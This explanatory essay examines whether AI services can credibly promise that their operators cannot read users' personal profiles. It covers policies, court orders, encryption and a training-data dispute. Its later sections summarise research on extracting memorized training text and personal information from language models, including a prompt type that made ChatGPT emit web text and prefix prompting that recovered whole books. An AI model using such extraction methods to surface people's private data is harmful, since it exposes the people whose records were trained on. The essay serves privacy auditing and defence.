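# Verifying claims that an AI holding personal profiles cannot disclose them to its operators

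## What the promise says and whom it is meant to keep out

Many AI services hold detailed personal information about their users: medical records, private messages, months of past conversation. A few of the companies behind these services promise that they cannot read it themselves. Such a claim is a custodial promise. The system holds the data, but its operator (the company that runs the service, along with its staff, its administrators and anyone who can compel them) supposedly cannot read it. In *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta promises that nobody outside a conversation can get at the messages, "not even Meta or WhatsApp". Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the servers Apple introduced in 2024 for its heavier AI features, has nearly the same words: "not even to Apple".

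People confide in ordinary chatbots even though they come without such a promise. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, observed that millions of users discuss symptoms, medication and grief in a setting that "feels confidential" but puts no real limits on what insiders can read. A custodial promise would be valuable to these users if it were true, but a short statement of it leaves out much of what is needed to test it. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) breaks a testable privacy claim into six parts: the asset protected, the observer, the channel the observer might use, the disclosures the claim permits, the guarantee and the evidence. If the promise doesn't name an observer, nobody can tell whom it protects against, and nobody can test it without evidence.

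An imaginary health assistant holds one million profiles, where a profile is the information a system holds about one identifiable person. Subscribers link their hospital records, talk to the assistant about their worries, and come back weeks later expecting it to remember. The company that runs the assistant rents its servers from a cloud provider. On its front page, the company tells subscribers about their profiles, "not even we can see them". It doesn't define what "them" covers, who "we" are, or what kind of inability it means by "can".

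### Where a profile sits

A profile can sit in four places, and they need different protection.

The model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output. If the company trains on its subscribers' conversations, some of that text may stay recoverable from the weights, which is called memorization. Deleting the original conversations from a database does not remove that text from the weights.

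During a conversation, the profile is in the context window, the text that the model uses to produce an answer. The window includes the subscriber's question, the exchange so far and any records the software has fetched. Its contents need not outlast the request unless another part of the system copies them.

Between conversations, the profile is kept in a memory store, a database from which the software fetches what seems relevant. *Opal* (Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) explains why personal assistants use one. Context windows and the memory inside protected hardware are both limited and expensive. A person's documents and messages soon outgrow a single phone, and people want to reach them from several devices. So most of the data moves to ordinary cloud storage.

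Servers keep logs of their own operation for debugging, billing or safety. These logs are easy to forget because nobody designs them to hold profiles. Apple gives the example of a load balancer, a machine that distributes incoming requests among servers, which may end up logging thousands of user requests wholesale while engineers troubleshoot a fault.

A real service can hold the same fact in several places. According to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, users can link medical records and fitness data, and the service also keeps a list of their conditions, medications and family history. Conversations that draw on the records stay in the chat history and can produce memories that affect later chats. A single blood-test result can therefore be in the synced records, in a chat about it and in a memory drawn from that chat. If the user disconnects the hospital account, OpenAI deletes the synced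 copy within 30 days, but anything that has entered the chat history stays until the user deletes those conversations. For the imaginary assistant, "them" has to mean every copy. If the company has locked only its memory store, its promise covers much less than its front page suggests.

### Will not, could not undetected, cannot

Andrew Ng's *How to Think About the Privacy of Cloud-Based AI* sets out four levels of cloud privacy: no guarantees, no exposure to outsiders, limited access and no access. With limited access, no human at the company looks at the data unless a legal process compels it or a safety filter flags the data. With no access, the company cannot reach the data under any circumstances. A company could also make a promise between these two, which Ng does not list, that it cannot look at the data without somebody finding out. Companies word all three promises much alike, but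 verifying each takes quite different evidence.

**The operator will not look.** This promise is a rule that the company sets for itself. OpenAI publishes a fairly specific one for its consumer services. A limited number of authorized staff and contractors may read user content to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or troubleshoot, to handle legal matters, and to improve the models unless the user has opted out. OpenAI says it monitors and logs all such access. The evidence for such a promise is written rules, staff training and access logs, and nearly all of it comes from the company. An outsider can confirm that the rule exists but seldom that people follow it. Apple makes the same complaint about cloud AI in general, saying that researchers usually cannot verify a service's claim that it does not log certain data, and that a later software version may start logging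 it by accident.

The company can also change the rule. On 23 July, OpenAI promised in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) not to train its models on conversations that use connected health records, whatever training setting the user had chosen. Its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), dated 19 November, allows it to use such conversations to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. OpenAI still excludes the synced records themselves, it published the new terms, and users can switch the setting off, so this was not a breach. But the promise that someone checked in July no longer held four months later.

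**The operator could not look without being detected.** Under this promise, access remains possible but leaves a trace that the operator cannot erase. In cryptography, *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, describes a party that is willing to cheat, but only if it won't be caught. This party falls between the "semi-honest" party, which follows the rules but studies what it sees, and the "malicious" party, which will do anything. Aumann and Lindell think it fits many business and political settings. As a rough calculation, if looking is worth *g* to the operator, and the operator expects to be caught with probability *p* and face a penalty of *L*, the threat deters it only when *p* × *L* is larger than *g*. The evidence therefore has to include a record that the operator cannot secretly rewrite, someone outside the operator who reads it, and a penalty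 large enough to outweigh the gain from looking.

Apple's promise that users' data is accessible to nobody else, "not even to Apple," rests partly on outsiders being able to detect a violation. Its devices send requests only to servers running software that Apple has entered in a transparency log, a public record from which nobody can remove entries unnoticed. Apple also writes and signs that software, so it could in principle approve a version that copies data out. But it would have to list that version in the log and publish it for researchers to examine. Apple allows itself up to 90 days between listing and publication, so researchers might not discover the copying until some time after the harm.

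**The operator cannot look.** This promise holds only if no combination of the company's passwords, staff and software can produce readable text. The evidence for it therefore concerns who holds the decryption keys, which software runs, and whether secrets can be extracted from the hardware, rather than what the staff intend. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) analyses a deployed product of this type, Meta's Incognito Chat, announced in May 2026, and compares it with the temporary chats that other companies offer. The two look much the same to a user, since both disappear from the history. However, OpenAI receives a temporary chat as readable text and may keep a copy for up to 30 days, during which a court could demand it. Meta processes an Incognito Chat inside an enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a computer designed to prevent the rest of the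 machine from reading its contents. A promise of this kind is always conditional. Christakis and Swire point out that Meta's protection depends on the enclave, the correctness of the code inside it, the chip maker, and the outside company that relays the traffic.

The wording alone rarely settles which promise a company has made. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) tells business customers that their content "is not available to OpenAI personnel for review". A footnote makes an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report them. The exception is reasonable, but it shows that a customer's content can still reach a human reader. In the same announcement, OpenAI previewed automated monitoring of content that stays encrypted under keys the customer controls. *Comparing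 OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* distinguishes "our employees can't see it" from "our systems can't see it", and this distinction applies to every custodial promise. Software that the company wrote has to unlock and read the content to scan it. The imaginary health company may be telling the truth about its employees while its programs read all million profiles every night.

### Who "we" might be

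Six parties could matter to the health assistant's subscribers, and a safeguard that stops one may do nothing about the next.

The mildest threat is a curious employee who has some access for work and looks at more than the work requires. Access controls and logs work reasonably well against ordinary curiosity. Sometimes the work itself involves viewing sensitive material. Kaviani and colleagues cite outsourced workers who were reviewing sensitive videos from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses.

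An administrator with full control of the servers is harder to stop, because the safeguards run on machines the administrator controls. Apple describes engineers using highly privileged access during outages, when someone backing up a live server could accidentally copy user data. Criminals try to steal administrators' credentials to get this access, so this category includes anyone who succeeds. In a traditional design, every application server holds credentials for the whole database, so an intruder who controls one server can reach any of the million profiles.

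When the company acts deliberately, it can do more than any of its staff. It writes the software, decides who gets access and can release a new version at any time. Internal rules don't protect against the company, because it makes them.

A court may compel a company to disclose profiles that it has no wish to look at. In *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect its zero-retention customers, since it had never kept their data. The threat of detection does little to prevent disclosure under a court order, because the company complies openly. Having nothing readable to hand over would help, but the health assistant exists to remember people and stores a million profiles.

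The words "not even we" do not literally cover the cloud host, a separate company that owns the building and the machines. Kaviani and colleagues note that a host can log every access to storage without attacking the enclave, and that the pattern of which records a system fetches can reveal nearly as much as the question itself. Apple faced the problem in 2026, when it began running some of its AI features in Google's data centres.

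The last party is the chip maker, whose hardware enforces the isolation and produces the proof of which software is running inside it. A flaw in the chip or dishonesty by its maker would undermine every protection that depends on it. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* covers the move to Google's machines, which use Intel and Nvidia chips. For components that could leak user data, Apple requires the proof of the software to rest on at least two independent vendors. A small health company renting standard servers may well depend on a single vendor for that proof.

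### Why encryption does not settle the matter

Companies often support a custodial promise by saying that the data is encrypted. Data can be encrypted at rest (on a disk), in transit (across a network) and in use (while a processor works on it). Encryption at rest protects against someone who steals the disk, and encryption in transit protects against someone who intercepts network traffic. Neither necessarily keeps the operator out, because in an ordinary service the operator's own software holds the disk's encryption keys and decrypts the data that arrives over the network. For example, OpenAI encrypts all ChatGPT conversations at rest and in transit, with additional encryption for connected health information, and its rules also let authorized staff read user content for the purposes listed above.

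Messaging apps keep their operators out with end-to-end encryption. The servers relay an encrypted message that only the recipient's phone can decrypt, which works because the servers don't need to read it. With a chatbot, the recipient is the model, which runs on the operator's side because a large model needs more computing power than a phone has. To produce an answer, the software splits the text into small pieces, converts each piece into a list of numbers and runs those numbers through the model's weights. Properly encrypted text looks like random noise, so the same arithmetic gives a useless answer. Ordinary AI inference (running a trained model) therefore needs readable text, which is Apple's stated reason for ruling out complete end-to-end encryption.

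Protection in use is meant to close that gap. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes the usual method, in which data stays encrypted in the computer's memory and an isolated environment decrypts it only when the computation requires it. Apple and Meta both built their systems around isolated processing and made them stateless, so no user data remains after a request or session ends. This means they have no memory store to guard, but the user has to start afresh each time. The health assistant can't be stateless because it has to keep personal profiles. Kaviani and colleagues found no existing system that gave personal AI memory end-to-end privacy, so they designed *Opal* to provide it. The imaginary company is claiming more than Apple or Meta claim for these systems, and pointing to their designs would not be enough to support its claim.

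### What to ask of the health assistant

A good answer about one part of the system does not carry over to another, since the strongest lock on the memory store does nothing about text that has entered the weights. "Not even we can see them" has to survive these questions separately:

1. What do the company's written rules allow, who can change them, and would anyone outside learn of a breach?
2. Has the company trained a model on profiles or conversations, and can anybody recover them from it?
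3. When the model has a subscriber's profile in its context window, does it withhold that profile from other people who ask for it, the company's staff included?
4. Does the model run where the company cannot look, and can a subscriber's phone check this before it sends anything?
5. Who holds the keys to the million stored profiles, and can the company obtain them, for instance by way of account recovery?
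6. What leaves the protected part of the system all the same, in logs, in usage statistics or in safety signals (short alerts about suspected misuse that omit the underlying text)?
7. What could the company or its cloud host learn by tampering with machines in its physical possession?
8. If auditors have examined the system, which version did they see, what did they leave out, and did the company fix what they found?

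## Checking what a written access policy can secure

An access policy is a rule about who may see which data. It may be a rule for staff, such as that support agents open a profile only when the subscriber asks for help, or an instruction to the model, such as never to reveal one subscriber's records to another. A policy is easy to write and anyone can read it, so it is usually the first evidence a company offers for a custodial promise.

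A written access policy alone doesn't support the claim that the operator cannot see the profiles, because the operator writes the policy and is free to change or break it. The operator also holds the model's weights, the decryption keys and the logs, and sets the model's instructions, and it can change any of these. At best, the policy is evidence that the operator will not look.

### Whether the premises are true

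The operator's freedom to rewrite its policy has some limits, at least for data it already holds. In 2004 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Gateway Learning, the company behind the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. Gateway had promised not to rent out customers' information, rented it out, and then applied a revised policy to families who had signed up under the old one. The FTC treated the retroactive change as unfair, and Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. A company that reuses old profiles under new terms therefore takes a legal risk in the United States. It has much more freedom over data from future conversations, as OpenAI's change to its health terms between July and November showed.

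The operator of an ordinary cloud chatbot holds the weights, keys and logs, but this isn't true of every service. Some people run openly published models on their own computers, which Christakis points out removes the provider's training, human review and retention altogether. They usually get a smaller, less capable model without features such as persistent memory. A company could also leave the decryption keys with its customers. In cases like these, the system's design may justify the word "cannot", and the written policy adds little. The argument fully applies to the imaginary health assistant, whose own software unlocks a database of a million profiles.

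Instructions telling the model not to disclose profiles would protect them only from people who ask through the chat, even if the model obeyed perfectly. In most services, these instructions are a block of text that the operator's software places before each conversation. The operator can edit that text, run the same model without it, or open the database directly.

The weakest step in the argument may be the one from "free to break the rule" to "able to look". People often say "can't" about things the law forbids, as in "a landlord can't read a tenant's post". In that sense, which is a fair use of the word, a company bound by a strict enough contract can't look at its subscribers' profiles. The difference may not matter much for a curious employee who would lose a job for looking, but a thief who steals an administrator's password ignores the contract, and a court can override it. A company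 that means "we are not allowed to" should write that, since a subscriber who reads "not even we can see them" will probably take it as a statement about the technology.

### What consumer terms allow

Most chatbot companies don't claim to be unable to read conversations, and their terms show how much a policy can permit while the service still feels private. Christakis compared the published terms, help pages and on-screen settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as of February 2026. The study establishes what the companies reserve the right to do with ordinary adult accounts, but it didn't cover business contracts or audit the companies' internal practices.

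All five trained their models on consumer chats by default and reserved the right for humans to read conversations. Only Gemini warned users of this in the interface, telling them not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Depending on the provider, a human-reviewed chat can stay on file for up to three years after the user deletes it, and safety scores may stay for seven years.

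Users can opt out of training, but at two or more of the services, one click on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button overrides the opt-out for the whole conversation without telling the user. At another provider, agreeing to help improve the model also extends retention from 30 days to five years, unless the user deletes the chats. The rules can also vary with the form of the data. Google doesn't use recordings from Gemini's live voice mode for improvement by default, but a separate, broader setting covers the transcripts of the same conversations. OpenAI keeps voice clips for as long as the chat stays in the user's history and schedules them for deletion within 30 days after that, with exceptions for security and legal retention.

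Christakis judges the companies' promises not to sell data to be genuine. The promises don't stop a company from passing conversations to contractors, and users typically cannot find out which contractors see readable text. They also don't stop the company from using the conversations itself. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on ChatGPT's free tier and its Go subscription. Personalisation was on by default and, if the memory feature was also on, used past chats and stored memories to choose the ads, which doesn't require any staff member to read a profile.

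By default, OpenAI doesn't train on what enterprise customers type or receive, but users of personal accounts have to opt out, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). A hospital and a patient who use the same model may therefore have quite different protection.

Few users seem to know any of this. Christakis cites a British study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks, and a 2024 Consumer Reports survey in which 45% of Americans thought chatbot companies should never store health information. According to the study, nobody has yet measured, in a large representative sample, what users believe happens to a message after they send it.

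One of Christakis's remedies would keep the policy but make it easier to check. Companies could notify users when a conversation goes to a human reviewer, or give them a log of the kinds of access that have occurred. Another, which Christakis calls Sealed Mode, would build limits into the service on what the company can do with health and other sensitive conversations. Christakis and Swire later found most of Sealed Mode in Meta's Incognito Chat, where a human can review a message only if the user chooses to report it. They argue that terms reserving broad rights for the provider are not a credible basis for trust when people confide medical or financial details.

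### What holds a company to its word

A written access policy still has value. Companies keep most of their promises, partly because breaking them is expensive. How strongly a policy binds a company depends on the arrangements around it, and a reader can ask about each of them.

Contracts with business customers bind the company most directly. A hospital that licenses the health assistant can demand a ban on training on its data, a right to inspect, and damages for a breach. In some contracts the company agrees to keep no data after answering a request. Ordinary subscribers lack that bargaining power and accept the company's standard terms.

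Access logs deter staff if somebody reads them. According to the FTC's 2023 complaint against Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, one employee watched thousands of recordings from the cameras of at least 81 women over several months in 2017, until a colleague noticed. Ring couldn't determine how many other employees had done the same, because it hadn't monitored their access. A log would have shown this. But in most companies the operator also owns the log, which makes it weaker evidence of the company's own misconduct than of an employee's.

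Many companies also require a second person to approve any access to sensitive data. If, to use invented numbers, each of two employees would misuse a profile on one occasion in a hundred, and they decide independently, both would agree to misuse it on only one occasion in ten thousand. This is why the practice works well against individual curiosity. But it requires the two employees to decide independently. An approver who accepts every request adds no protection, and a manager who wants the data can instruct both employees.

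A common form of certification for cloud companies is the SOC 2 report, in which an outside accounting firm checks a company's controls against published criteria. In the fuller version, the firm tests a sample of evidence over a period, often between three months and a year, to see whether the controls operated. This provides evidence that staff follow the access policy, but it doesn't show that the company cannot read profiles, because a company can pass while its own staff hold every key, as long as it controls who uses them.

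Data protection law applies to the company itself. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, collect it for specified purposes, and report most data breaches to a regulator within 72 hours. The maximum fine for the most serious violations is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. US law relies more on punishing deception. A company that makes a false privacy claim may face lawsuits from the FTC, state attorneys general and its own customers.

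Even fines of this size may not deter a company that is unlikely to be caught. Suppose the imaginary health company has a turnover of €50 million, so its maximum fine is €20 million. If it secretly trained a model on profiles and outsiders had a one-in-fifty chance of discovering this, the expected fine would be at most €400,000. Damage to its reputation would add to the expected loss, but a company that expected to gain €1 million from the training might still go ahead. Larger fines and a higher chance of discovery would both help deter it, but a written policy does not make discovery more likely.

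### Zoom's encryption claims

The FTC's case against the video-meeting company Zoom suggests how long it can take to discover a false privacy claim. Since at least 2016, Zoom had told customers that it protected meetings with end-to-end encryption, including in guides it wrote for the health-care industry. In its complaint of November 2020, the FTC alleged that Zoom's servers held keys that would have let it access the content of customers' meetings, except in a product that customers hosted on their own servers. The FTC also alleged that Zoom used weaker encryption than it advertised, and that it left some recorded meetings unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days after promising to encrypt them as soon as the meeting ended.

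On 31 March 2020, when the pandemic had moved much of working life onto Zoom, The Intercept reported that Zoom meetings were not end-to-end encrypted, contrary to the company's main claim. A Zoom spokesperson confirmed to the reporters that the company could not offer such encryption for video meetings at the time. Zoom had made the false claim for almost four years, and the FTC announced its settlement about seven months after the report.

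The FTC settlement required Zoom to run a security programme, undergo an independent assessment every other year and stop misrepresenting its privacy practices. Zoom paid no fine, since the FTC generally cannot impose one for a first deception of this kind, though it can for breaking a settlement order. Two of the five commissioners dissented, objecting that the deal gave affected customers nothing. In 2021, Zoom settled a private lawsuit by customers for $85 million, about 3% of its revenue in the year to January 2021. That suit also covered other complaints, including the sharing of data with Facebook.

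The case supports both sides of the argument about policies. The law did eventually constrain Zoom, which corrected its claims, accepted outside assessment and later introduced real end-to-end encryption. But by then doctors and patients may have spent years relying on a false statement when they spoke, and no settlement can make a past conversation private. The FTC also didn't need to show that anyone at Zoom had listened in, because the company had falsely claimed that it couldn't. An outsider could expose this by asking who held the keys. If Zoom had promised only that its staff would not listen, the reporters would have had far less to check.

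### How a court overrides a deletion promise

A court can order a company to break a promise that regulators would otherwise punish it for breaking. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023, alleging that OpenAI had infringed copyright by training on the newspaper's articles, and other publishers brought similar claims. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often the model reproduced their work, and they worried that OpenAI was deleting that evidence along with users' chats.

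On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. Under the order, a chat that a user deleted would disappear from the screen but remain on OpenAI's servers. The order covered consumer accounts and many business users of OpenAI's models, though not its enterprise customers. OpenAI objected that it would have to break its privacy commitments, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, let the order stand in June.

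OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. It resumed its usual deletion practice but had to keep the chats it had already preserved. OpenAI said only a small legal and security team could access them.

The next dispute was about disclosing chats, which goes further than preserving them. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. It later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats. It estimated that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant chats. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details. Stein upheld that decision on 5 January 2026.

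The judges did consider privacy. They relied on the sample being small compared with the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI held, on the removal of identifying details, and on a protective order restricting who could see the chats. Stein also noted that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phones the government taps. These protections reduce the harm considerably, but people with access can still read the chats, and removing names and addresses may not disguise someone who has described a rare illness, an employer and a family quarrel in one conversation.

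By July 2026 the publishers had asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting ChatGPT logs and for hiding, over two years, tools that could search its training data and outputs for their work, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. These are accusations, but they illustrate how an operator can face complaints whether it deletes chats or keeps them. In early November the publishers, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

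Any promise by the health assistant's company to delete profiles is subject to court orders, whether or not the promise says so. A court in an unrelated dispute could order the company to stop deleting profiles, and then to hand some of them over. The subscribers wouldn't be parties to the case and might learn of it from the news. A good internal policy wouldn't protect them, because the company would be obeying the law. What a court can obtain this way depends on what the company holds in readable form on the day of the order. Whether a court could also compel the company to change its software to collect more is a separate question.

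### What OpenAI could and could not rule out

A dispute in September 2026 concerned a less visible use of private data. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent almost a year working on the equations that describe how fluids move. They used AI models throughout, including OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that one of its internal systems had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about those equations that carries a $1 million prize.

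Buckmaster had already asked OpenAI's staff whether the model had trained on or had access to the Codex sessions that held all the pair's drafts. They replied that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer, according to the statement quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. "I do not know whether our data was used," he wrote, adding that he was not accusing anyone.

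OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) states that neither its researchers nor its AI agents had seen the two mathematicians' work before publication, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. However, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.

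The next evening, Smithsonian Magazine reports, the company told *The New York Times* more firmly that it was "categorically" impossible for anything Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the previous two months to have affected the system, through training or otherwise. That period begins in early July. It includes the pair's breakthrough, which *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) dates to 15 August, but leaves out most of their year of work. The denial also doesn't cover Alpöge's prompts. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on a social network for mathematicians, asked why the denial stopped at two months and how OpenAI could now be certain about something it couldn't rule out earlier. Perhaps the company had checked the cut-off date of the model's training data, which would explain both the certainty and the narrow period, but the quoted statement gives no reason.

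There is no public evidence that the mathematicians' drafts contributed to the proof, and there is some evidence against it. OpenAI points out that the two sides' proofs differ significantly. They also proved different results on a related problem, the Euler equations, where only the mathematicians' version included an outside force on the fluid. But Buckmaster had no way to check for himself. Every statement about what went into training came from the company, which changed its position within a day.

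Turning off the training setting wouldn't have solved this. A second mathematician, Thom, had turned it off on 29 June and was later surprised that OpenAI's Astra model had reached a result by the same unusual route he and a colleague had taken. Sharma (2026), in *Plainly dishonest*, notes that users cannot audit the setting and that it doesn't show how earlier chats were used. Thom did not claim proof, but he asked OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial. OpenAI had not responded publicly by 10 September.

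The same gap would worry the health assistant's subscribers. De-identification removes names, but an original idea or an unusual medical history can remain in the text. Removing names may also make it harder for the company to work out later whose data it used. Willison asked someone at OpenAI whether a secret that one user typed into Codex could later appear in another user's answer. The employee said the company took great care to prevent this, but wouldn't describe how.

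## Checking whether profiles can be recovered from a trained model

If a company trains a chatbot on users' conversations and the model memorizes some of the text, one user's secret can appear in an answer to another user. Extraction means recovering memorized text by querying or inspecting the model. Researchers have measured memorization and extraction since well before the Codex dispute, mostly on models whose training data they could examine. Their results help assess a company's claim that nobody can extract subscribers' profiles from its model.

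### Why training leaves text behind

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training runs real text through the model and adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. For a document made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, training reduces a quantity called the loss:

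loss = −log [ f(x₁) × f(x₂ | x₁) × … × f(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) ]

A language model is trained to estimate the probability of each token given the ones before it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that the best possible solution to this task is to memorize which token follows each passage in the training data.

Suppose the imaginary health assistant's training data includes a sentence that gives a subscriber's name and insurance number. Learning general patterns, such as that insurance numbers consist of digits, lowers the loss on that sentence a little, but the loss can't fall much further unless the weights encode the number itself. Someone who types the first half of the sentence may then get the second half back.

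A large model can reproduce a few of its training documents word for word even if it does no better on almost all the others than on new text. Many researchers used to think that large models didn't have this problem, because they train on enormous amounts of text and do nearly as well on new text as on their training text. The loss of OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, was only about 10% lower on its training data than on other text. But that figure is an average, so it doesn't rule out that the model memorized some documents.

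### What a test can measure

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorization, which concerns a model's weights, from extraction, which concerns its outputs. A model may never output some of the text it has memorized, so the result of a test depends on how the testers look for that text.

Testers who have the training data can measure *discoverable memorization* by giving the model the beginning of a training passage. If the model outputs the exact continuation, it has discoverably memorized the passage. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) defines a passage as *extractably memorized* if someone without the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it.

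*Membership inference* means working out whether a particular record was in the training data, without necessarily recovering its contents. This can be harmful too. If the health company trained a model only on subscribers with HIV, anyone who learned that a person's record was in the training data would know that the person has HIV.

A test also has to rule out coincidence, since a good model can complete a common phrase without having memorized it from any particular document. Researchers therefore usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Nasr and colleagues chose this length after comparing recent news articles with older training data. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and doubled that figure to be safe. A phone number is far shorter than 50 tokens, so researchers who study personal data instead plant chosen values in the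 training data, keep similar values out of it, and compare how well the model predicts the two groups.

### Early results on GPT-2, GPT-Neo and ChatGPT

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of public web text. Carlini and colleagues generated text from the model, selected 1,800 passages that looked memorized, and checked them with OpenAI's help. More than 600 were exact copies of training text, and one gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. Some of the copied text appeared on only one web page, though it could be repeated several times on that page. OpenAI had also trained the model on the whole collection about twelve times over.

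That experiment established that extraction was possible but not how much a model memorizes. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured this on GPT-Neo, a family of four models with public training data. They gave each model the beginnings of passages from that data and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Three things made this more likely:

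- **Size.** A tenfold increase in the size of the model raised the share of passages it completed by 19 percentage points.
- **Repetition.** The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the training data, but they reproduced frequent ones much more often.
- **Context.** The largest model completed 33% of the passages when it received 50 tokens of the preceding text, and 65% when it received 450.

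The researchers deliberately included many repeated passages, so these percentages are much higher than they would be for typical training text. As a control, they tested GPT-2, which had trained on different data. It completed about 6% of the same passages, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Most of the difference therefore came from memorization rather than skill at predicting text.

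Models are harder to audit because they output some training text only when the tester already has a long stretch of what precedes it. Carlini and colleagues concluded that a correct audit probably requires the training data. For the same reason, a former partner or employer who already has part of a subscriber's record may be able to recover more of it from the health assistant than a stranger could.

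ChatGPT appeared to be about 50 times more private than any earlier model. When Nasr and colleagues tried the existing extraction methods on the version then available, only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to copied passages, versus about 0.85% for a comparable OpenAI model without the chatbot training.

The researchers then found a type of prompt that made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and produce ordinary web text. These prompts made it emit training text about 150 times as often as the earlier methods did. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters, along with the personal information of dozens of people. They reported the flaw to OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

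Other people had noticed the same odd behaviour that summer without realising that the output was training text. Nasr and colleagues recognised it by matching it against nine terabytes of text collected from the web. Private medical conversations would not be in such a collection, so an outsider who saw a fragment of one in a chatbot's answer would have trouble telling whether it was real or made up.

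### Low averages and repeated attempts

A low average rate of memorization can hide a few records that the model has memorized completely. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 publicly downloadable models for memorized passages from 200 books. They took 50 tokens from a book, calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50, and repeated this throughout the book. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%.

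Researchers found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of the passages they sampled from a collection of nearly 200,000 books, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Passages that the model would reproduce at least one time in a hundred covered 91% of the first *Harry Potter* book, but less than 0.4% of the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*. The researchers obtained a nearly exact copy of the *Harry Potter* book by prompting the model with the book's first few words.

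Famous books are widely quoted online and private profiles are not, so the rates for books don't apply to the health assistant. But its company could report an equally reassuring average. If a model reproduced 0.6% of the text in a million profiles of equal length, it could have reproduced a short phrase from each one or the complete profiles of 6,000 people.

A 0.1% threshold for extraction is stricter than it may seem, because even if a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 90%, the probability of the whole passage is only 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues also checked their threshold on books published after Llama's training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to it.

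A small chance of success also grows with repetition. If one attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each independent attempt has a probability *q* = 0.001 of recovering a profile, the chance of recovering it at least once in *n* = 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With 3,000 attempts it is about 95%. A test that makes only one attempt per profile can therefore miss nearly everything a persistent attacker would find. For 10,000 such profiles, one attempt at each would recover about ten, while a thousand attempts at each would recover about 6,300. The attacker would still have to pick out the right answer from hundreds of wrong ones, which is easier if they can check the answers against another source.

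The formula can also show that a risk is small. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models of up to about one billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) to run one of the strongest known membership tests. On their scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score stayed below 0.7 when each model had trained once on an amount of text typical for its size. Repeated training on the same text made membership easier to detect. For one model, the score rose from 0.57 after the first pass through the data to 0.80 after the tenth.

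Hayes and colleagues then took the 1,000 passages that the test had most confidently identified as training text. The test was correct for 713 of them, but they couldn't extract any of those 713 at a meaningful rate. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success, which gives a *q* of about one in 100,000 by the formula above. The two kinds of test evidently detect different things, so a company that has run only one of them can't use its result in place of the other's.

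### Personal data in fine-tuned models

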